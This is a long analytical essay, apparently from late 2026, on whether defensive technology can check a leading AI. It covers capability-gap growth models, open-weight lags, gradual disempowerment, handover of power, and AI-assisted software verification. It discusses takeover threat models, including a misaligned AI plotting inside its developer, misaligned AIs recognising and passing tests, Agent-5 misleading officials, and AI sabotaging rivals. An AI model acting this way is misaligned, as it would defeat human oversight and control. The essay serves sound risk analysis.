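In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described three ways competing AIs might improve. If they all grow exponentially, doubling at a steady rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, and an AI that starts slightly ahead gets further ahead. His worst case was a sudden jump, in which one developer finds, for example, a way to increase computing power 100-fold, uses it immediately and then makes all the other discoveries before anyone else.

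Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.0 and a follower has 0.9. Under exponential growth, the leader stays 1.11 times as capable as the follower. A simple formula for faster growth is dx/dt = x², where x is capability and t is time. Under this formula, an AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast, and an AI that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t.

| Time | Exponential: leader and follower | Ratio | Faster than exponential: leader and follower | Ratio |
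|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 and 1.5 | 1.11 | 2.0 and 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 and 2.2 | 1.11 | 10 and 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 and 2.4 | 1.11 | 100 and 8.3 | 12 |

The follower's delay stays constant in both cases. Under the faster formula, the follower reaches each of the leader's levels 0.11 units of time later, or about five months if one unit is four years. That delay gives the leader an 11% advantage at the start and a 12-fold advantage near the end. The formula gives the leader infinite capability at time 1, which is impossible, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. But the leader might be far ahead by the time growth slowed.

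A sudden 100-fold jump would raise the ratio from 1.11 to 111. The ratio would fall back as soon as the follower made the same discovery, unless the leader had used the interval to find something better or to stop the follower. The most important factor in this case is how long the discovery stays secret.

Saying that a model is "months behind" therefore means little unless we also know the growth rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete about half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double about every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months among models from 2024 and 2025. At the old rate, a model six months behind could handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's. At the newer rate, the figure would be about 30%, and if the doubling time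 fell to one month, it would be under 2%. Nobody knows how these ratios of task length translate into the chance of winning a conflict.

### The argument over six months

Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was "probably too big of a lead" for defenders to overcome, given how fast he expected AI to improve. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence within 2027, so a follower six months behind would be only about halfway there when the leader reached superintelligence.

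The advance might take longer than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, they calculated, the same advance would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. A six-month lag would then be about a third of that period, which is still far behind.

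In a reply under Kokotajlo's post, Davidson says a six-month delay "seems fine" when a takeover and new infrastructure both take years. This works only if defense is quicker to build than attack. Suppose the leading AI needs three years to build the factories and robots for a takeover, and defenders need two years to install filters and secure equipment. Defenders who start six months late still finish six months before the attack. But if both projects take two years, the defenders finish six months too late. They could make up the six months by starting before they had the best AI, which is possible for air filters but harder for defenses that nobody has invented.

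The leader would also build more factories during its lead. If its robot industry doubled every year, a six-month head start would give it 1.4 times as many robots as a rival growing at the same rate. If both industries doubled every three months, the same head start would give it four times as many.

Davidson's reply is weaker if the leader can stop its rivals without building factories. The mergers and business failures that Kokotajlo expected might take only months, and companies that had merged or failed couldn't use the extra time that slow construction gives defenders. Governments could block the mergers, though, so this danger depends on political choices as well as on the speed of AI.

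### Whether AI research will feed on itself

The most likely cause of faster-than-exponential growth is AI improving AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a November analysis for the research organization Forethought, divides this process into three steps. A more capable AI does more research work, this adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces a still more capable AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of computing power, producing an intelligence explosion.

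His evidence came from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Davidson thought this showed that the first step was much stronger than he had believed. The amount of useful research work had grown quickly, although the models had improved only about as much as they normally would in two years. He also became a little more optimistic about the third step, since some of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier.

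He changed his mind least about the second step, where a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold everything back. Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the view that extra research work is almost useless without more computers but is consistent with the more moderate view that computing power will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. Some new algorithms might also work only in very large models, in which case researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic had removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the public report.

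Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion was more likely than he had thought but "far from inevitable". But bottlenecks would not necessarily protect a defender. Suppose computing power limited progress to five times today's pace, and both the leader and the follower reached that limit. Growth would be steady again, and the leader's proportional advantage would stop rising. A follower six months behind would still be behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

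Lifland and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from METR's figures. They calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of AI 2027's forecast. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down considerably. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than his coauthors did, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

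### Evidence that progress has sped up

OpenAI provided another kind of evidence on 22 November, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

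The change could have a temporary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it succeeded, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then catch up quickly on model size. In that case, the steep line reflects delayed gains arriving together and would not continue for long.

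This explanation is only partly reassuring, because it describes something like a small version of Buterin's sudden jump. A company that solves one problem can release a large store of earlier improvements within months. Rivals would have little warning, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thought this possible but unlikely, and added that OpenAI acknowledged its sample was small.

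Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz observed that, by this measure, OpenAI's models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before it answers. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

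The growth of reinforcement learning might also explain the speed-up at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and neither company's progress sped up again afterwards. If Anthropic was only adopting reasoning models at scale about a year later than OpenAI, METR may have overestimated how much AI assistance contributed. Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures, but not on the fourth, which tests programming with few attempts and no outside tools.

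OpenAI's head start of about a year on reasoning models, an important method, put it ahead of its rivals, but Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. This supports Buterin's hope that competitors can stay within reach of one another. However, Kokotajlo fears that a later AI would use its lead to buy up or sabotage its rivals, which the leading AI of 2024 could not do.

Kaplan wrote in a December post that most of the recent growth in capability came from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Leads based on algorithms might be short, because ideas can spread through published papers or employees who change jobs much faster than companies can build data centers. But such a lead could also go unnoticed, because outsiders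 can detect a rival's chips more easily than its unpublished ideas. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which gives rich companies an advantage in finding new ideas.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Defenders who don't want to depend on a company or government would probably use open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

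The gap between open-weight models and the leading models has changed less than one might expect. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. The gap widens between releases, because a downloaded model does not improve while the leading developers keep releasing new ones.

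Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months in early 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, with the best closed models able to handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a single large advance by a closed developer could undo that.

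*How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model for a public test. Defenders would face attacks that nobody had published beforehand, so the private figure may be the better guide.

In cybersecurity, where defenders may need the help most, open models seem to lag the frontier by somewhat more than Raschka's three months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported six to seven months. A defender using the best open model would therefore already have about the lag that Kokotajlo considers too long. Defenders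 can survive that lag while AI improves at today's rate and no leading AI is trying to take over.

These figures leave out unreleased models, so they probably understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka warned that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and OpenAI's published curve includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. If the leading company used each model internally for three months before releasing it, and open developers released theirs immediately, a public gap of three months would mean a real gap of six months. Defenders should worry about the real gap, because a misaligned AI would most likely do its early plotting inside the company that developed it.

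### Spreading capabilities to limit a lead

Kokotajlo treats the leader's advantage mainly as something to predict, while Buterin argued in his reply to AI 2027 that its size is open to debate and that people can change it. He argued that if a single dominant power is itself a danger, it is a mistake for American companies to race to beat China or for well-meaning people to help a leading company win faster. He would rather support projects such as Public AI, which aims to make AI available as a public service. He also wanted the people who run infrastructure to get new AI capabilities soon enough to use them for defense.

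Suppose that sharing research raises the follower's starting capability from 0.9 to 0.99. Under exponential growth, the leader's advantage falls from 11% to 1% and stays there. Under the earlier formula for faster growth, the leader is only twice as capable at time 0.99, instead of 12 times, but by time 0.999 it is 11 times as capable. If one unit of time is four years, sharing cuts the follower's delay from five months to about two weeks but postpones an overwhelming lead by only 13 days. Spreading capabilities is therefore a good way to keep a balance of power under steady growth, and it can shorten the lead created by a sudden jump if the discovery gets out. It does little against runaway growth unless something slows that growth.

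AI models that run on ordinary consumer hardware would not help much with the balance of power, because they are usually much weaker than the leading models. In 2024 Buterin suggested exempting them from regulation. They do have other benefits, since people can keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs, and nobody can change it without their consent. But Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to protect people from the strongest, and the second-strongest would need a data center.

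Spreading capabilities also gives them to attackers. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. The attacks worked on six versions of Firefox, cost roughly $1,000 per version, and required only one click from the victim. Firefox publishes its code, as d/acc recommends, and an attacker with a good model can exploit that openness before the update arrives. Hospitals would be exposed for longer, because they often take much more time than browser users to install updates.

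A company can block harmful requests to a model on its own servers, but not to a copy that someone has downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series. The model was only a few months behind leading American models, and it refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology.

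A long open-weight lag thus helps some of Buterin's aims and hurts others. It leaves independent defenders weak against the leading AI, but it also gives them time to find and fix flaws before criminals can download a model that finds the same ones. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shrinking lag leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. If misuse were the only danger, a one-year lag might be better than a three-month lag.

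Developers could reduce this conflict by giving new models to hospitals, software maintainers and rival laboratories some months before releasing the weights. Defenders could then stay close to the leader without everyone gaining the same capabilities at once. But someone would have to decide who counted as a defender, and Buterin hoped to avoid that kind of central judgment.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

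Several measurements could show whether growth is becoming faster than exponential. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. Lorica wants to track how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI. Neither figure is enough alone, because AI could do nearly all the work while a shortage of computers still delayed experiments. Companies would also have to report how fast their models improved for a given amount of computing power. If that rate kept rising while the supply of computers grew no faster than before, it would be strong evidence for Davidson's loop.

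The next few points on OpenAI's loss curve will help too. If gw is right about the backlog, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up its two years of delayed improvements. If advances in AI are speeding up AI research, the curve should stay steep or get steeper.

Measuring the size of a lead would require results for unreleased models from several companies. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. Mowshowitz noted that such scores are hard to compare between companies because models differ in their training data and in how they divide text. Independent testers could avoid much of this problem by giving all the internal models the same private tasks, both before and after reinforcement learning.

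None of these would show whether six months is too far behind. Testers could examine that more directly by having a model defend a simulated hospital network against a model released six months later, and repeating the test with each new generation. AISI already tests models on simulated networks. If the older model held out about as often each time, Davidson's confidence would look more reasonable, at least for hacking. If it lost more often with each generation, defenders would need models much closer to the leader than open-weight models are now.

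## How people could lose control without being attacked

A six-month lead matters most if the leading AI has to overpower somebody. But in AI 2027, people lose control more than two years before anyone releases a weapon. Other researchers describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they rely more on AI, with no single attack or seizure of power. This can happen even if no AI plans a takeover.

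Leaders could give authority to an AI they wrongly trust. Companies and governments that rely on AI could outcompete those that rely on people. AIs could also gather property and influence lawfully. Air filters and secure software would do little to prevent this, so supporters of d/acc have to rely on the democratic part of their programme.

### Leaders who trust the wrong AI

In AI 2027, Agent-5 gives officials such excellent advice that they have good reason to ask for more and check it less. People who distrust the AI have only ambiguous evidence, while its supporters can point to a string of successes. Once the AI helps to run weapons programmes and factories, officials can still order a shutdown, but they depend on the AI to tell them when one is needed and on machines it controls to carry out the order.

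Air filters would have no germs to catch here. Secure software keeps out intruders, but the officials gave this AI access themselves. Fact-checking tools would find little wrong with the advice, and they would need the company's internal records to detect what Agent-5 had left out.

Hardening could still help officials who changed their minds, because an AI that couldn't easily kill or hack everyone would have less to threaten them with. But they would first have to discover their mistake, and a passing test result wouldn't show how reliable the tests were. Suppose one in five AIs of this kind is misaligned, and every aligned one passes its tests. If 90% of the misaligned ones fail, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If only 20% fail, because misaligned AIs usually recognize the tests, the chance is about 17%.

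### Handing over power on purpose

Some people would deliberately give an AI control once they were sure it was aligned. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes this as a common vision of success among people who build AI in San Francisco. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. As Teslo reads him, Scott Alexander would let people ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once they had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

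Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or how most of humanity would have consented to it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's personal estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with higher support inside the AI companies. Amodei has rejected the idea for himself and for Anthropic, but Williams doubts him because other Anthropic leaders have made statements that seem to favor it.

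OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

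Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's post but thinks opposing a handover isn't a plan, because he expects strong pressure to let a superintelligence take charge once it exists.

A deliberate handover and a mistaken one would look alike from the outside. In both, leaders examine an AI, decide that it is trustworthy and give it powers that they may not be able to take back. People who favor a handover therefore need to test an AI's trustworthiness just as everyone else does, and their tests must be much more reliable because nobody could correct an error afterwards.

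### Competition that favors AI over people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI deceived anyone. It gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

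Suppose one hospital lets an AI plan its staff rota, then set its budget, and eventually make most of its diagnoses. A second hospital has a doctor review every decision, so it treats fewer patients for the same money, and insurers start sending patients to the first. The second hospital can either copy its rival or close. AI workers also cost little to duplicate and don't need a minimum wage. As people come to expect automation, fewer spend years training as doctors, which makes it harder to go back to relying on doctors.

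The effects spread beyond the hospitals. People who earn less have less to spend, so companies pay less attention to what they want. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in its favor. Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, when an idea ruined the community that held it, the idea tended to die out too, but AIs could keep such ideas going without human believers.

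Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments or income from shares, while AIs make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich. A pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also ends with displaced workers unable to pay for what they need to survive.

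Two earlier essays describe parts of this process. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano worried that AI would make people much better at pursuing things they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than things they actually want, such as less crime. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a hypothetical future in which automated companies trade mostly with one another. By the time people realize these companies are using up resources humans need to live, the companies are too well defended and too useful to stop.

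People could find it hard to notice that they were losing control. Suppose companies that keep people in charge of important decisions start with 90% of the economy and grow 5% a year, while companies that leave those decisions to AI start with 10% and grow 15% a year. The automated companies would overtake the others after about 24 years and have 90% of the economy after about 48. In the first 24 years the other companies would also triple in size, so their owners might feel things were going well. With growth rates of 10% and 50%, the automated companies would overtake the others in about seven years.

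Hardening doesn't slow this kind of loss of control, and it might speed it up, because a hospital is more willing to let an AI run its wards if criminals can't hack it. Fact-checking could help voters see through a misleading campaign for automation, but it wouldn't dissuade a hospital manager who automates because a competing hospital really is cheaper.

### Why a balance among AIs may make this worse

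Competition creates the pressure to replace people with AIs, and evenly matched rivals feel it most. A company with a huge lead can keep some slow human committees, but it may feel that it has to drop them once a competitor is only a month behind. Buterin's proposal to have many AIs of comparable power, so that none can take over, could therefore increase this pressure.

Making every AI loyal to its user would not remove the pressure to take people out of decisions. If a hospital manager asked a perfectly loyal AI how to keep the hospital open, it might honestly answer that doctors should stop checking routine decisions. Each hospital would be right to take this advice, but if they all did, doctors would have little influence over medicine. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not enough.

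Keeping AI as a tool that people steer runs into the same problem, as Buterin conceded in 2023. A country could require all its hospitals to keep doctors in charge, and then none would lose patients to a domestic rival for doing so. But if it applied such rules to its whole economy and army, it would fall behind countries that didn't.

A single dominant AI would face no such competition, but it would be the concentration of power that d/acc is meant to prevent. The alternative is for rivals to agree on limits, as the two governments do in Plan A when they cap economic growth. OpenAI's proposed limits would also need agreement among competitors, but they might not be strict enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because that doesn't require AI far beyond human understanding. An AI slightly better than most employees and much cheaper could be enough.

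Competition gives people some protection as long as they have money to spend, because companies try to please them. For example, some patients will pay extra to see a human doctor. That protection would weaken if most people's incomes fell.

### AIs that acquire property lawfully

An AI doesn't need legal personhood to control property. A company can own land and hire staff, and its human director can approve whatever an AI proposes. Any person or program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. Kulveit and colleagues briefly mention that some AIs may in effect own themselves.

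A superintelligent AI could earn money by selling services and use it to rent computers for more copies of itself. Later it might buy power stations, hire lobbyists and fund research that suited it, all through voluntary transactions. A misaligned AI could gain a great deal of influence this way before it did anything illegal. Even if the AI weren't misaligned, it could bid up the price of land and electricity.

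AIs that started with almost nothing would probably take a long time to acquire a large share of the world's wealth. Suppose AIs without effective human owners had $1 billion between them, in a world whose wealth was $500 trillion and grew 5% a year. They would need about 30 years to reach 1% of the world's wealth if their holdings grew 40% a year, or about 13 if their holdings doubled every year. Governments would have time to respond, provided they knew who controlled which assets. AIs could control that share much sooner if the human directors of large companies left the real decisions to them, as competition would push directors to do.

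Secure software would protect the AI's bank accounts along with everyone else's. The useful defenses here are legal, such as competition law, taxes, and rules requiring every company to name a person who is liable for what it does. Privacy technology could hide an AI's control of a company, but it could also let a director prove they are a real person without giving their name. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible, and Buterin has reported progress on using them in government identity documents. The proofs could not show whether the director does more than sign papers.

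### What the democratic half of d/acc could do

The aims of d/acc have always gone beyond survival. In January 2025, Buterin wrote that the goal was to "preserve human agency", by which he meant both freedom from interference, including by superintelligent bots, and having the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. He also warned that humans as a whole could lose power to AIs.

Some of the tools he favors help groups make decisions. On pol.is, people vote on one another's short statements, and the software shows which statements win support from groups that usually disagree. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. A city considering an AI to assign hospital beds could use pol.is to look for conditions that doctors and patients both accept, and a prediction market to estimate whether waiting times would fall. A personal AI running on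 a resident's own device could explain the contract without revealing to the supplier who was likely to object.

These tools would help people work out what they want and say so, but they would not give a government or company any new reason to listen. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them, a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes could consult them thoroughly and still ignore what they said.

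People could also come to rely on the tools themselves. A resident who lets a personal AI read the contract, form a view and cast the vote has handed over that decision, even if the AI is loyal. AI traders would probably make prediction markets more accurate but leave people with a smaller role in them.

Collective decision tools are therefore likely to be most useful early, while voters can still pass laws that give them a lasting claim on the economy. Such laws could give everyone shares in AI companies or reserve certain decisions for people. Buterin is sympathetic to broad ownership, and in his November 2026 essay he called it a very natural instinct to want something so important to prosperity to belong to all of humanity rather than to a small group in one country. But broad ownership depends much more on tax and property law than on the defensive technologies that make up most of his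 programme.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says these scenarios leave out how people would react. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main driver of events and extend current trends into the future. In their scenarios, he says, feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He would expect strikes, political movements and conflicts, and countries that adopt AI at very different speeds. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

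This is a fair criticism of any claim that the outcome is inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "not necessarily", because companies could use their growing wealth to weaken opposition. So the disagreement is mostly about how strong the opposition would be. People may also be more willing to go through Roland's door if a rival already has.

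Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support, since people are clearly noticing. OpenAI and Anthropic both felt they had to publicly reject a handover. But neither statement makes it cheaper to keep people in charge, and late opposition might be violent. Jedlička expects that just anticipating superintelligence could cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity".

He also points out that beliefs about the future can be self-fulfilling, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and bring it down. The employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to AI rule may hold such a belief. If enough people in his position share it, few of them will work on alternatives.

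The link between a government needing people's work and respecting their wishes is also weaker than the theory suggests. Norway became rich from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and remained a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still needed its citizens for almost everything else.

### Labor's share of American income

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, workers should be getting a smaller share of income, and in the United States they are. Their share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure in a series that began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

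Most of that fall came too early for modern AI to have caused it. The Federal Reserve's Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly near 54–57% since 2010, so at least seven of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000 had probably gone before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) names automation, globalization and weaker unions as causes.

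The more recent decline may not have much to do with AI either. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). If AI were replacing many workers, output per hour should be growing unusually fast, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 that is close to the average since World War II.

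By a different measure, workers' share of income fell below half in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers' pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income. The two measures aren't comparable, so the difference between them does not mean that workers lost three percentage points in one quarter.

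Even a fall in labor's share caused by AI would not by itself show that humanity was losing influence, because the money workers lose goes to shareholders, who are also people. That makes a society less equal, but people as a whole lose control only if the owners also stop deciding how to use the money. Daco does not think labor's share has to stop falling at 50%, though. In the 1990s, the gains from computers reached workers after a few years as cheaper software spread, and Roytburg warns there is no guarantee that the gains from AI will reach them on the same timetable.

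Evidence that people are delegating more to AI is clearer, but the examples are still mild. Programmers who let Claude Code act without asking permission can read the resulting program and undo its changes. It would be much harder to review and undo an AI's decisions about a national budget.

### Signs that the process is under way

Rising wages would not be good evidence that people still have influence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow for a time while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. The measurements below would be better evidence, although a worrying result on any of them could have an innocent explanation.

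| Measurement | Warning sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How often people overrule an AI's decisions | They almost never do, or it makes no difference | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| How long a hospital or ministry can work without its AI | The time falls from weeks to hours | Useful technologies often have this effect, as electricity did |
| Consumer spending as a share of the economy, now around 70% in the US | It falls for many years | An investment boom, such as the building of data centers |
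| The share of taxes that comes from people's work and spending | It falls, and governments then neglect schools or ignore voters | Voters chose to tax companies more |
| Property held by companies in which no person makes real decisions | It grows quickly | Better records reveal existing cases |
| The price of land, energy and food compared with ordinary incomes | It rises while most other things get cheaper | War or a bad harvest |

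If several of these measures moved together in many countries, that would be much stronger evidence than a change in any one of them. Governments already collect the figures on spending, taxes and prices, but hardly anyone collects the others, and companies may not want to reveal them.

The second measurement would be the easiest to start. A government could require essential services to work without AI for one day a year, the way schools hold fire drills. If a hospital couldn't get through the day, its managers would have little power to refuse whatever the AI proposed, even if they were still officially in charge.

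## How well defenses have been built so far

Buterin's argument works only if people install defenses before a hostile AI attacks. He expects a world with powerful AI to install them quickly, while his critics expect them to come too late. By December 2026, AI was finding weaknesses faster than ever, but fixing them still depended on volunteers, budgets and building managers.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

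In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs that certain programs built from 123 open-source libraries cannot crash. Programmers build other software from such libraries, so a flaw in one can affect thousands of products. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work, which is an example of formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

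Google's OSS-Fuzz project already fuzzes these libraries, running small test programs on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. But there are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs of 64 megabytes, so testing can't try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of the test programs that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof checker Rocq then verified each proof.

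The project took a few weeks, whereas experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

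A proof like this supports Buterin's argument more than any number of fixed bugs could, because it holds however clever the attacker is. If no input under 64 megabytes crashes a program, a superintelligence can't find one that does. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, as long as they trust the much smaller program that checks it.

But the guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the tests exercise, and it assumes one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory, a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Most servers use other chips. A week later, the security company Zellic published a proof for a complete program on the far more common x86 chips. Leip (2026) believed this proof to be the first of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

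A program can also be insecure without ever crashing. For example, Anthropic's models found a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let outsiders log in with an administrator's powers (Anthropic, 2026). To rule out flaws like that, someone has to write down exactly who should be able to do what. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing this specification has become the hard part now that AI does much of the proving. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but Buterin also expected flaws of this kind to survive.

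Attackers can also target the software that a proved program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a compression program that had a proof of correctness and finding a bug in the software beneath it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Most software has no such proofs, and its developers depend on finding flaws and fixing them one by one. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 newly published flaws in 2026 by 9 November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the total above 100,000 by mid-November and reported that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, much the same share as before. Because the number of flaws had doubled, that share amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 700.

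Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives a closer view of what happens to a flaw after an AI finds it. Anthropic and its partners use its Mythos models to search important software. Anthropic's figures for open-source projects on 2 November were:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
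| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm told the project's maintainers, in some cases without a review | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

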